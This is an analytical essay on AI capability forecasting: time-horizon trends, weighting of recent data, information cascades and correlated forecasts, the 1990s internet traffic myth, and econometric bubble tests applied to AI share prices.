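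Newer results fit both trends. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, covers the November update by Kinniment and colleagues and reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The slower trend would have risen from 12 hours in February to a little over 30 by November, and the faster one to a little over 50, so a 40-hour week lies between them. Faisal also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Starting from 40 hours, task length would reach a working month around the beginning of July 2027 at that pace, or at the end of that year if it doubled every 196 days.

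### When growth levels off

A common objection is that exponential growth cannot last, and that early exponential growth often turns out to be the first part of an S-shaped curve. The simplest such curve is the logistic:

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where L is the ceiling and t₀ is the date at which growth starts to flatten, halfway up. While y is far below L, the curve is almost exactly L × e^(−k·t₀) × e^(kt), an ordinary exponential. A high ceiling with a late turning point and a low ceiling with an early one produce nearly the same data.

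Two logistic curves could both pass through 12 hours now, one with a ceiling of 1,000 hours and the other with a ceiling of 10,000. If each started with a 131-day doubling time, the first would now be doubling every 132.6 days and the second every 131.2. That difference is too small to detect when METR's interval is 54 days wide, but the first curve would reach its turning point in 2.3 years and the second in 3.5, at ten times the level. METR gives this difficulty as a reason for not fitting logistic curves, and adds that it has seen no sign of slowing.

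The time horizon may have no ceiling, because a system that could finish a task of any length would have an infinite horizon. Todd reports that many people therefore expect growth to speed up, since the planning and error correction needed for a task of several weeks should also work for one of several months. A commenter on Todd's article replies that a junior developer who handles multi-week tasks well can't necessarily lead a project lasting years. So long tasks may need new skills, but this doesn't establish when growth would slow.

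The objection is therefore right that growth in computing power and spending must eventually slow, but the capability curve contains almost no information about when. A forecaster who expects progress to level off by a certain year needs evidence that a particular input, such as chips or money, will run short by then. Without such evidence, it is better to allow for a slowdown at an unknown date. If progress has a 10% chance of stalling each year, a trend that needs 1.4 years to reach its target has an 86% chance of getting there without a stall, and one that needs four years has a 66% chance. Farmer and Lafond's tests support a modest allowance of this kind. They found that progress was somewhat slower than forecast more than 11 years ahead, but found no significant bias over shorter periods.

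### How much weight to give recent data

Forecasters have recently erred in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) describes having seen fairly strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. In January 2026, Cotra started from the long-run trend, adjusted upwards for the possible acceleration, and predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Within two months Opus 4.6 had made the 24-hour forecast look too low, and by November the best models had roughly reached the 80th percentile. Cotra's title includes the word "again", and repeated misses in the same direction are a sign of giving recent data too little weight.

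A standard formula from statistics gives a reasonable compromise. The weight on the recent growth rate should be

w = s² / (s² + K²/m)

with the remaining weight on the long-run rate. Here m is the number of recent years, and s is how much the underlying rate tends to change from one period to another. If s is 0.64, the gap between the 131-day and 196-day trends, K is 1.5 and m is 3, then w is about 35%. The horizon would double every five and a half months and reach 167 hours in 1.7 years. The evidence that reasoning models brought a real acceleration is a reason to choose a larger s. Doubling it raises w to 69% and brings the date forward to 1.5 years. The choice of weight moves this date by less than three months, so forecasters should spend more effort on getting the width of the range right than on defending one doubling time.

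A single new model should get much less weight than three years of data. Todd made this point when Claude Mythos seemed to be ahead of trend, arguing that one result should barely change the estimated slope. The result can still change the starting level, but because the measurement is noisy, the level should move only part of the way toward it. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and twenty minutes. At a 131-day doubling time, its successor two and a half months later should have reached about eight hours, but METR measured 12. Starting the forecast from eight hours instead of 12 would delay every date in the first table by about two to four months, depending on the doubling time.

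The right weight also depends on how far ahead the forecast is. With three years of data, errors in the estimated growth rate account for a quarter of the variance one year ahead but 57% of it four years ahead. Recent data are therefore a good guide to next year's models. A forecast for 2030 should rely more on the long record, unless the forecaster can name a cause of the recent pace that will last until then.

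## Finding out whether forecasts are copied from one another

Forecasters usually consider other people's dates as well as their own reading of the data, and they feel more confident when those dates match theirs. Agreement among twenty people is strong evidence if they reached their dates separately, but it is worth little more than one opinion if nineteen of them adopted the twentieth's forecast. The dates look the same in both cases, so we have to find out how people arrived at them.

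### How stories spread

In *Narrative Economics* (2017), the economist Robert Shiller argues that popular stories help to cause booms and recessions. By a narrative he means a simple story or explanation that people like to repeat, because it stirs other people's feelings or seems to serve their own interests. It can be true, false or a mixture. Shiller describes narrative contagion, the spread of a story from person to person, with a model that Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927 for diseases:

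dS/dt = −cSI

dI/dt = cSI − rI

dR/dt = rI

S is the number of people who have not yet picked up the story, I is the number who are spreading it, and R is the number who have stopped spreading it. The constant c measures how easily a spreader convinces someone new, and r is the rate at which spreaders lose interest.

The number of spreaders grows whenever cS is greater than r. At the start nearly the whole population, N, is in S, so a story starts to spread if cN/r is above 1. That ratio is roughly how many people an early spreader convinces before losing interest.

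Shiller's example has 100 people, one of them a spreader, with a contagion rate c of 0.005 and a rate of losing interest r of 0.05. The ratio, c times the population divided by r, is 10. The number of spreaders peaks at 67, when only ten people have not picked up the story, and then falls towards zero. If spreaders lost interest ten times as fast, the ratio would be 1 and the story would die out. A ratio of about 1.4 is enough for a story to reach half the population, so a slightly catchier version of an old story can suddenly spread widely.

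In this model, talk about a story rises and falls even though c and r never change and no event confirms or refutes the story. A forecaster who notices that people have stopped talking about imminent AGI should not infer that something has discredited the idea. People may also keep acting on a story after they stop repeating it, so a date can remain in forecasts after everyone has forgotten the argument for it.

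Some data fit this pattern. Shiller cites Bauckhage, who found that a version of the model matched the rise and fall of internet memes reasonably well. Shiller's own example is the Laffer curve, which relates tax rates to tax revenue. Arthur Laffer reputedly drew it on a restaurant napkin in 1974, but it became famous only after the journalist Jude Wanniski told the napkin story in 1978. Newspaper mentions peaked in 1981 and then declined for years. But Ronald Reagan was elected president in 1980 on a promise to cut taxes, so political events could have caused much of the rise and fall in mentions.

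Shiller concedes that he knows of no controlled experiment showing that narratives cause economic fluctuations, and that events may cause the narratives instead. Marginal Revolution's *The macroeconomics of narratives* (2024) quotes newer evidence from the economists Joel Flynn and Karthik Sastry, who used language-processing software to measure the narratives that firms adopt. Optimistic narratives spread from firm to firm, and firms expanded after adopting them, but the narratives did not predict how well the firms would later do. This is better evidence than a hump-shaped curve because it compares the narratives with later results.

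A good fit to attention data cannot show that a story is false. In *The power of a good idea* (2005), Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues fitted epidemic models to the spread of Feynman diagrams, a method of calculation that physicists in the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union took up after the Second World War. The models fitted well, yet the diagrams worked and physicists still use them. One version of the model included sceptics who spread their doubts in the same way, and six years of data were not enough to determine whether the adopters or the sceptics would win. Attention data alone would not show whether AGI is near, either.

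### When following others is rational

People can copy one another without being gullible. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews models in which a group learns very little even though everyone in it reasons correctly.

Their simplest model can be applied to forecasting. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol announce in turn whether AI will reach some level by 2030. Yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and each person has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. They hear one another's answers but not the reasons. Ann follows her evidence and answers yes, so Bob can infer what her evidence was. Bob's evidence also points to yes, so he agrees. Even if Carol's evidence points to no, she rationally answers yes, because she has two pieces of evidence for yes and only one against.

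Carol would have given that answer whatever her evidence was, so the next person learns nothing from it. That person is in the same position as Carol and also answers yes, and so does everybody afterwards. This is an information cascade, in which people do best by ignoring their own evidence. If Ann and Bob had disagreed, their answers would have cancelled out and Carol would have relied on her own evidence. On average, fewer than four people use their own evidence before a cascade begins.

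If each person's evidence is right 70% of the time, the cascade settles on the wrong answer about 16% of the time, however many people join it. If 21 people instead shared their evidence and followed the majority, they would be wrong less than 3% of the time. The cascade does worse because most people in it never reveal their evidence.

Cascades are also fragile. Everyone in a cascade knows that it may rest on just two people's evidence, so a modest piece of public news can reverse it. Bikhchandani and colleagues find that when the truth can change, behaviour can change much more often than the truth does.

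AI forecasters usually give a date or a probability instead of a yes or no, which reveals more of what they know. If Carol could say 70% where Bob had said 84%, readers could see her doubts. But many people round to a familiar year, and news reports shorten an argument to a date, so some of that information is probably still lost.

### The internet that doubled every 100 days

In the late 1990s, people throughout the telecommunications industry repeated that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Andrew Odlyzko, then a researcher at AT&T, and his colleague Kerry Coffman gathered the available data. Their 1998 paper, *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, estimated that traffic was growing by about 100% a year.

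Their later estimates, in *Growth of the Internet* (2001), cover the main American networks. The last column of the table shows what traffic would have been if the popular claim had held from December 1996.

| December | Estimated traffic, terabytes a month | Doubling every 100 days from 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 16.3 | |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
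| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

The claim had once been nearly true. Traffic grew 92-fold between the end of 1994 and the end of 1996, doubling about every 112 days, as web browsers and flat-rate pricing brought the public online. Growth then slowed to a doubling about once a year, as in the early 1990s. That was still far faster than any other communications service. By the end of 2000, the claimed growth rate implied over a thousand times the actual traffic.

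Many apparently separate authorities had the same source. The US Department of Commerce reported the 100-day figure in April 1998. Odlyzko (2010), in *Off-topic: historical query concerning the Internet bubble*, traces it to a white paper by the software company Inktomi, which credited Mike O'Dell, the chief scientist of UUNET. UUNET, owned by the telecommunications company WorldCom, ran one of the largest internet networks. In *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, Yochi Dreazen of the *Wall Street Journal* found that WorldCom was also the only source for reports by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

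As people repeated the claim, they turned a statement about one company's equipment into one about everybody's internet use. Odlyzko writes in a later message that O'Dell and his colleague John Sidgmore were mostly describing capacity, the amount of data a network could carry, and only on UUNET's own network. At the end of 2000, O'Dell himself wrote that traffic doubled each year while capacity grew eightfold. UUNET did little to correct the misunderstanding. Dreazen quotes its chief operating officer telling the *Washington Post* in September 2000 that internet usage had doubled every three months for five years.

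Others, including the former FCC chairman Reed Hundt and *Business Week*, repeated versions of the claim. James Crowe, the head of the network builder Level 3, told financial analysts that it proved fibre could not keep up with demand. Odlyzko shows in *Internet growth* that the claim was easy to check. If traffic had doubled every three months since 1994, by the end of 2000 each of the world's internet users would have been receiving about 1.5 million bits a second, day and night. Most had modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits a second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

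Companies built networks for the traffic in the story. According to Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash*, the miles of long-distance fibre grew fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, and better equipment let each fibre carry 100 times as much. Capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold. Demand grew so little because the internet accounted for only 10% of long-distance bandwidth in 1997. Voice calls made up 45% and were growing by 10% a year, and private data networks made up the other 45% and were growing by 40%. Four years at those rates gives

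0.10 × 16 + 0.45 × 3.8 + 0.45 × 1.5 ≈ 4

so even someone who knew the true growth of internet traffic would have gone badly wrong by applying it to the whole network.

Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reports that companies spent $35 billion on fibre-optic networks in two years. Dreazen later wrote that only 2.7% of American fibre was in use. Bandwidth prices fell by an average of 65% a year for two years, and most long-distance data carriers filed for bankruptcy protection, even though the internet kept growing throughout.

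In 2010 Odlyzko asked members of a network operators' mailing list whether they had believed the claim at the time. According to his summary, veterans of large networks were sure by the late 1990s that it was false, while newcomers at small firms often took it seriously. One contributor's traffic had grown a thousandfold in two years. The veterans kept quiet partly out of loyalty to colleagues and partly because the story helped them win budgets. A forecaster who counted public statements would have found near-unanimous support for a number that many of the best-informed people did not believe.

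### The swings of 2025 and 2026

AI forecasts changed direction at least twice between early 2025 and early 2026. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and encourages people to work on AI risk, described the changes in a podcast episode recorded in January 2026 and added an update to the written version in February.

Forecasts first became shorter in late 2024 and early 2025, after OpenAI released the reasoning model o1 and announced o3. The models' higher scores on mathematics and coding were real, and they were new evidence, but much of the other support for shorter forecasts was repetition. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company knew how to build AGI, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted "a country of geniuses" in a data centre within two or three years. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by the AI Futures Project, then described AI taking over AI research in 2027. Its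 writers expected superhuman AI programmers about a year and a half later than in the scenario, so anyone who took the date from the title was copying a forecast that the writers did not hold.

Later in 2025, forecasts moved the other way. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected arrival of strong AGI went from July 2031 to November 2033 over the year. Forecasters had new evidence for this change too. Reasoning models had improved at mathematics and code but not nearly as much at tasks such as booking a flight. More than two-thirds of their gain seemed to come from longer thinking time, which developers could not keep multiplying without far more chips. The AI Futures Project also corrected its model to account for improvements becoming harder to find, which made its forecast dates one to two years later.

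But many of the people who became more cautious relied on Toby Ord's analysis of what reasoning models cost to train and run. Epoch AI later replied that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year, and 80,000 Hours points out that Ord's estimate of training efficiency used thin data from early models. If a hundred forecasters had moved their dates because of Ord's analysis, these criticisms would weaken all hundred revisions. The podcast's host was not confident that the technical results explained the change of mood at all.

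Some people at the time told a more extreme story, that GPT-5 had failed, AI had "hit a wall", and the products were close to useless. According to 80,000 Hours, they were mostly journalists and academics. Their story can be checked in the same way as the 100-day claim, starting with what someone had measured. Reasoning models had disappointed people who hoped they would soon handle everyday tasks. But the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising faster since 2024, and GPT-5 was on that faster trend. As with UUNET's capacity, a true statement about one part of the field did not hold for the whole.

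By February 2026, forecast timelines were shortening again. Anthropic and OpenAI had released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day, and METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was the longest time horizon it had measured. These were new results, but there were also striking anecdotes. A Google engineer reported that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had taken an hour to reproduce a system her team had spent a year exploring, although the result was only a prototype. People can easily drop that caveat when they retell the story. 80,000 Hours thought the renewed excitement had good grounds but was probably overshooting, and did not yet know whether progress had sped up. It suggested that models might instead have become useful enough for ordinary workplaces, in which case people would adopt them in a burst even if the models were improving at a constant rate.

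Forecasters had new evidence by the end of November. METR had examined internal data at Anthropic and measured longer tasks, mathematicians had the autumn's proofs to study, and OpenAI had published its loss data. Forecasters who chose an earlier date because of these results were responding to evidence, though the companies had supplied much of it, while those who were only following what everyone else seemed to be doing added no information.

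The swings were larger than any change in the capability trend, as Epoch's index kept rising at about the same rate throughout. Forecasts can reasonably change while a trend holds steady, for instance when someone discovers that an input is running out. But people who became much more optimistic, then much less, then more again within about fifteen months were probably responding partly to one another.

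### Forecasts from people with a stake

Leaders of AI companies benefit when investors and recruits believe that AGI is close. They also see unreleased models and internal results, so their forecasts can contain information that outsiders lack.

One way to weigh a prediction is to ask how likely the person would be to make it if it were wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI within three years a 40% chance. An executive with a stake in AGI would predict it 90% of the time if it were coming and 75% of the time if it were not, so hearing the prediction should raise the forecaster's estimate to 44%. An outsider with no stake would also predict it 90% of the time if it were coming, but only 30% of the time if it were not, so the outsider's prediction should raise the estimate to 67%. The executive's stake makes the prediction weaker evidence, but lowering the estimate in response would be a mistake.

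In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer", according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). In January 2025 he had said three to five years. Counting from the date of each statement, the earlier range runs from January 2028 to January 2030 and the later one from October 2028 to October 2029. The midpoint has moved from early 2029 to spring 2029, so the newer forecast gives nearly the same date even though it sounds much shorter. It is still mildly encouraging evidence, since a forecast normally drifts later as years pass without the event.

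Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). This does not contradict Hassabis, who means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, a higher bar than "minimal" implies. Legg's forecast is more useful in one respect, because its probability and deadline let people soon check it against what happened. But Hassabis and Legg work at the same company and see much of the same evidence, so their views should not count as independent.

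People can also have a stake in a forecast that makes their own position look worse. At the end of 2000, Odlyzko persuaded managers of AT&T's internet service that total traffic was only doubling each year. Their own traffic was growing fourfold, so AT&T was gaining market share instead of losing it. Many of them seemed disappointed. The story that they were losing market share had helped them get money from the rest of the company, and some had come to believe it. Critics of AI can become attached to their predictions in the same way.

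### How many independent forecasts there are

If forecasts have errors of similar size, and r is now the correlation between any two people's errors, then n forecasts are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. The formula comes from comparing averages. Independent errors partly cancel when we average them, while a shared error remains however many people we ask.

With 20 forecasters and a correlation of 0.6, the result is 20 / 12.4, or about 1.6. If each forecaster's date is typically wrong by five years, the average of 20 independent dates would typically be wrong by 1.1 years, but with this correlation it would be wrong by 3.9 years. Recruiting more people hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1/0.6, or about 1.7, independent forecasters. Five forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.1 are equivalent to about 3.6 independent forecasters, more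 than twice the figure for the original 20.

Nobody can measure this correlation for AGI dates, because the errors will be unknown until AGI arrives. Forecasts that move together do not prove that their errors are correlated, since good forecasters should all respond to good evidence. A forecaster therefore has to estimate r from how much people's data, models and reading overlap. People who have never spoken to each other can still have correlated errors. For example, if they all extrapolate METR's time horizon, any mistake in how METR timed its tasks will affect every date.

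### Practical checks

The most useful precaution is to have forecasters write down their probabilities and reasons before they see anyone else's. When they then compare forecasts, the reasons matter more than the numbers, because ten people who agree may all be relying on the same argument. In the example with Ann, Bob and Carol, sharing the evidence itself would have prevented the cascade. Letting people answer anonymously also helps. The network veterans might have spoken up sooner if they had not had to contradict colleagues in public.

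We can trace each published forecast back to the data or argument it came from. Doing this for the 100-day claim would have shown that a government department, a regulator and a white paper all got it from one company. We can then check what the original source measured, when, and for whom. People who repeated the 100-day claim confused traffic with capacity, and growth in 1996 with growth in 1999. In AI, people may repeat a result about coding as a claim about all office work, or a scenario as a prediction.

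Changes to a forecast are easier to check than the forecast itself. A forecaster who moves a date should be able to name the result that prompted the change and say roughly how much difference it made. If many people revise their forecasts in the same month and none of them can name a new result, they are probably copying one another. It also helps to convert phrases like "within three years" into calendar dates and to record which definition of AGI each person is using, because relative dates and differing definitions can make an unchanged opinion look new.

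Finally, a forecaster can extend a growth claim a few years ahead and see what it implies, as Odlyzko did with modems. If a company says that its use of computing power doubles every three months, it will need about 4,000 times as much in three years. The forecaster can then ask where the chips and electricity would come from. A claim that fails this test may still describe the past year correctly, as the 100-day claim nearly did for 1995 and 1996.

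## Dating a price boom and judging how much of it is justified

Share prices react to beliefs about AI within minutes, and every price change is dated. Prices could help forecasters tell when investors' confidence outran the technology and when it stopped doing so, if forecasters had a way to date a boom and to separate the justified part of a rise from the rest. Gartner's hype cycle is the best-known attempt to date booms, but it charts general expectations rather than prices, and it has done badly when people have checked it.

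### Whether expectations follow a curve

Gartner estimates that an innovation often takes three to five years to move through the hype cycle, although some drop out. Gartner has published hype cycle charts since 1995, so researchers can trace each technology's path.

In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016), the investor Michael Mullany reviewed 20 years of hype cycle charts after searching for an earlier review and finding none. The charts contained more than 200 technologies. According to a summary by TechRecipe, only a few of them, such as cloud computing and 3D printing, advanced along the curve as predicted. More than 50 appeared on only one year's chart.

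In *The hype cycle model* (2016), Dedehayir and Steinert looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and reported "incongruences". In 2024 The Economist extended Mullany's work and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation to excitement, then despondency, then widespread adoption. Many others came into wide use without that slump.

These counts are rough, because Gartner's analysts use their judgement to decide where each technology belongs. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told The Economist that the data are "vibe-based". Analysts who believe in the curve would tend to place technologies so that they follow it, which probably makes the cycle look more common than it is. Gerard, a critic of the cycle, quotes Mullany's explanation that the curve appeals to people because they remember the technologies that fit. Gerard adds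 that promoters of failed technologies like it because it implies that success must follow the slump.

Even when a technology does follow the curve, it is hard to tell at the time where on the curve it is. Nobody can identify a peak until expectations have fallen, so anyone who announces one earlier is forecasting a fall. Gartner (2024) did this in August 2024, when it put generative AI "over the Peak of Inflated Expectations". But private AI investment in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, as Wang and Chen report, and Anthropic's record flotation came more than two years after the supposed peak. Judged by investors' money, the call was far too early. Gartner could answer that it meant the mood among businesses that use the technology, and no observation could settle the matter because the curve's vertical axis has no units.

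### How the explosive-price test works

In 2015, Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu published the standard test for dating price booms, which central banks now use to watch for bubbles. In *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues describe the test's steps before criticising it.

Because investors must expect a bubble to grow at the return they require, and the payments behind a share normally grow more slowly, a price that contains a bubble accelerates away from those payments. The test assumes that a price without a bubble behaves like a random walk, in which the current level gives no clue to the next change. It then looks for periods when growth fed on itself, using the regression

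Δy(t) = α + β × y(t−1) + γ₁ × Δy(t−1) + … + error

where y is the logarithm of the price and Δy is its latest change. The γ terms allow for short-lived momentum. In a random walk β is zero. If β is negative, high prices tend to fall back, and if it is positive, prices rise faster the higher they get. With monthly data and a β of 0.02, a gap between the log price and its starting level would grow by about 2% a month and double in about three years.

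The test statistic is the estimate of β divided by its standard error. Statisticians usually run this regression to see whether β is below zero. The bubble test is "right-tailed": only large positive values count as evidence of a bubble. Because the statistic doesn't follow the usual bell curve when prices are a random walk, testers simulate thousands of random walks to see how large it gets by chance. The 5% critical value is the one that only 5% of the simulations exceed.

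The choice of period matters, since a boom and the crash after it can cancel out in one long sample. For each month, the test therefore runs the regression on every window that ends in that month and is long enough, and keeps the largest statistic. The shortest window allowed, as a share of a sample of T observations, is

r₀ = 0.01 + 1.8 / √T

For the 372 months from 1975 to 2005, this comes to about 38 months, which leaves roughly 56,000 windows to try. Searching that many windows makes large values more likely by chance, so the simulations have to repeat the same search.

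A boom starts in the month when the largest statistic rises above its critical value and ends when that statistic falls back below it. To judge whether the sample contains any boom, testers compare the highest of these monthly statistics with a separate critical value.

Chen and colleagues ran this test on the Nasdaq Composite, an American index with many technology companies. The highest statistic for 1975 to 2005 was 2.199, just above the 5% critical value of 2.175, and the test dated two episodes, one in May 1996 and one from November 1999 to March 2000. When they extended the sample to 2025, the highest statistic was still 2.199, but the critical value rose to 2.239. The result was then significant only at the 10% level, and the 1996 episode disappeared, although no price from the 1990s had changed. The dates this test produces are therefore estimates that depend on the sample.

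A rival method tries to predict when a boom will end. Didier Sornette and colleagues fit the log-periodic curve

ln p(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^m + C(t_c − t)^m × cos(ω ln(t_c − t) − φ)

to a rising price p. With B negative and m between zero and one, the price climbs ever more steeply towards the critical time t_c, when the boom is most likely to end. The cosine adds swings that get quicker as t_c approaches. The curve has seven adjustable numbers, so quite different end dates can fit the same prices almost equally well, and Wang and Chen warn that it needs careful calibration.

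Its public forecasts have a mixed record. In 2009 Sornette's group warned in July that a boom in Chinese shares would probably end between 17 and 27 July, and the Shanghai index peaked on 4 August. But in 2002 Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou predicted that American shares would fall severely from about early 2003 into the first half of 2004, and shares rose strongly over that period instead.

### What the tests find in AI shares

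AI companies' share prices swing much more in some months than in others, so a test that assumes constant volatility can mistake a burst of large movements for explosive growth. Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, built a test that allows volatility to change, with separate thresholds for the start and end of an episode. They applied it to twelve large technology and chip companies and found what they call exuberance in six between 2022 and 2026: Nvidia, Alphabet, TSMC, Broadcom, Palantir and Micron. An older test that assumes constant volatility flagged eleven.

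The paper's charts show Nvidia's episode running from January to August 2024, but its discussion of the results gives November 2023 to September 2024. The episodes at Alphabet, TSMC and Micron began in September or October 2025 and were still going when the data ended.

Six out of twelve is more than chance would produce, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. About 10% of shares without a bubble would exceed the starting threshold, so one false alarm among twelve would be normal. Sarkar and Wells also picked the companies from those with the highest market values in March 2026, which favours shares that had recently risen a lot. When they calculated 95% confidence intervals for the growth coefficient, only Micron's lay entirely in the explosive range. The other companies' prices were consistent with a random walk.

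An episode can also end before the price peaks, because the statistic falls when growth stops accelerating, and a price can keep rising long after that. Nvidia's shares reached $147 in November 2024, after the episode had ended by either set of dates.

Sarkar and Wells found no exuberance in the Nasdaq as a whole between 2020 and 2026, and neither did Chen and colleagues when they ran the standard test up to December 2025. But *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom* (Basele, Phillips and Shi, 2025) reports bubbles from December 2022 onwards in the Nasdaq and in six of the "Magnificent Seven", the largest American technology companies. It uses the standard test, which Phillips and Shi helped invent, on data from January 2017 to January 2025.

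| Study and method | Data for the index | Nasdaq during the AI rally | Individual companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basele and colleagues, standard test | 2017 to January 2025 | Bubble | Six of seven |
| Sarkar and Wells, changing volatility | 2020–2026 | None | Six of twelve |
| Chen and colleagues, standard test | 1975–2025 | None | Four of seven |
| Chen and colleagues, technology effects removed | 2006–2025 | None | Two of seven |

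Sample length may explain part of the disagreement about the index. With 611 months of data, the shortest window in the standard test is 50 months. A window that ends in December 2025 must therefore start by November 2021, so the test could not examine the recent rally without including the fall in share prices during 2022. A sample that starts in 2017 allows shorter windows.

An index can also show no sign of a boom while some of its companies are booming. If one company makes up 8% of an index and doubles in price while the rest gain 5%, the index rises by only 12.6%. Companies boom at different times too, as Nvidia and Alphabet did. *From Innovation to Speculation*, by the same economists (Basele, Phillips and Shi, 2026), reports exuberance in most of the seven companies, but concentrated in a few, such as Nvidia. The results for individual companies are therefore a much stronger reason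 to doubt particular prices than to think that investors had become too optimistic about AI in general.

### How a useful technology can look like a bubble

Chen and colleagues attack the assumption that a price without a bubble behaves like a random walk. They suppose that a new technology raises dividend growth by more and more each year, then by less and less, until everyone has adopted it. Investors who foresee this pay for it in advance. The extra value in the log price is

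T(t) = δ(t+1) + ρ × δ(t+2) + ρ² × δ(t+3) + …

where δ is the extra dividend growth in each period and ρ is a discount factor slightly below one. Until the extra growth begins, every term in the sum simply gets one period closer, so T grows by a factor of 1/ρ each period. In the same model, investors expect a bubble to grow by exactly that factor. At this stage the price alone cannot show which of the two is driving it.

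Suppose ρ is 0.95 and investors know that a technology will add 2, 4, 6, 4 and 2 percentage points to dividend growth in years 6 to 10. The last two columns show, in log points (roughly percentages), how far valuations and prices are above where they would have been without the technology.

| Year | Extra dividend growth | Price relative to dividends | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
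| 3 | 0 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| 5 | 0 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| 6 | 2 | 15.0 | 17.0 |
| 7 | 4 | 11.6 | 17.6 |
| 8 | 6 | 5.9 | 17.9 |
| 9 | 4 | 2.0 | 18.0 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.0 | 18.0 |

If investors have perfect foresight, shares get steadily more expensive relative to dividends for five years before the technology pays anything. The ratio then drops back to normal because dividends catch up with the price, which never falls. This would look like a boom and a crash on a chart of valuations, but a collapse in the price itself needs some other explanation.

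Chen and colleagues then simulated markets that had a technology boom but no bubble. At the 5% significance level, the standard test should have detected a bubble in about 5% of the simulations. It detected one in 93% when they applied it to prices with the long-run trend removed, and in 100% when they applied it to the ratio of prices to dividends.

Those rates depend on the technology being very large. In the main simulations, extra dividend growth rises to 15% per period and falls back to zero over 120 periods. This adds 0.5 × 120 × 0.15, or 9, to log dividends, which multiplies dividends about 8,000-fold. They estimate that the information technology boom of the late 1990s corresponds to a peak of about 7%. At a peak of 8%, the false alarm rates were 34% and 64%, and even that technology would multiply dividends about 120-fold. The rate for prices also depends on the discount factor,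 ρ. In the 15% case, it falls to 42% when ρ is 0.99 instead of 0.95. The simulations prove that a real technology can set off the test without any speculation, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens.

### Taking the technology out of the price

To apply the idea to real prices, Chen and colleagues had to estimate how much of the Nasdaq's value the technology justified. In years they assumed were free of bubbles, they measured how the index moved with productivity, investment in information technology and the number of patents. They used that relationship to predict later prices, subtracted the predictions from the actual prices, and ran the explosive-price test on the difference.

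For the dot-com boom, they estimated the relationship on data from 1975 to 1990. The May 1996 episode disappeared, and the main one shortened slightly, running from December 1999 to March 2000. The main episode's test statistic was 1.952, above the 10% critical value of 1.918 but below the 5% value of 2.175. The statistic falls below both values if the estimation period ends in 1988 or 1992, if the technology measures enter with a three-month delay, or if the estimate omits either IT investment or patents. This suggests that speculation drove the last four months of the boom, but that conclusion could easily be wrong.

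For the AI rally, they estimated the relationship using data from 2006 to 2019. The test statistic was −0.275, well below the 10% critical value of 1.810, and none of 121 alternative estimation periods indicated a bubble. Actual prices from 2020 to 2025 were on average about 17% below the predictions. For individual companies, a similar adjustment using revenue and research spending removed the signs of a bubble at Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet. Signs of a bubble remained at Tesla and newly appeared at Apple, where the adjustment fitted poorly.

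The finding for the AI rally is far more stable than the one for the dot-com boom, but it relies on estimates in which a rise in IT investment justifies an unusually large rise in share prices. In the estimates for 2006 to 2019, share prices rose by about 2.1% for every 1% rise in IT investment, compared with under 0.5% in the estimates for 1975 to 1990. If IT investment rises by 30%, the justified price rises by 75% under the newer estimates and by 13% under the older ones. A separate test rejected the hypothesis that these relationships were constant within either period.

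Enthusiasm can also raise the technology measures themselves, because high share prices help companies pay for data centres and research. If each 1% of overpricing raises the estimated justified price by k%, the adjustment leaves

remaining overpricing = (1 − k) × true overpricing

If shares are 40% too expensive and k is 0.75, the adjusted series contains overpricing of only 10%, which the test may well miss, and if k is 1 it contains none. Chen and colleagues accept this and interpret their two results differently. Feedback of this kind can only hide a bubble, so a bubble the test still finds after the adjustment is at least as large as it looks. When the test finds nothing, that result limits only the explosive growth left after the adjustment, because the test doesn't detect speculation that has already turned into investment.

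The test also detects accelerating prices rather than high ones, so shares that stayed 30% too expensive for three years would probably pass it. Investors in AI can take some comfort from the result for the Nasdaq, but it does not establish that prices were right.

### When investors are still learning

The investors in the table knew exactly how useful the technology would be. Real investors have to learn this, and the economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi showed that learning alone can make prices rise and fall.

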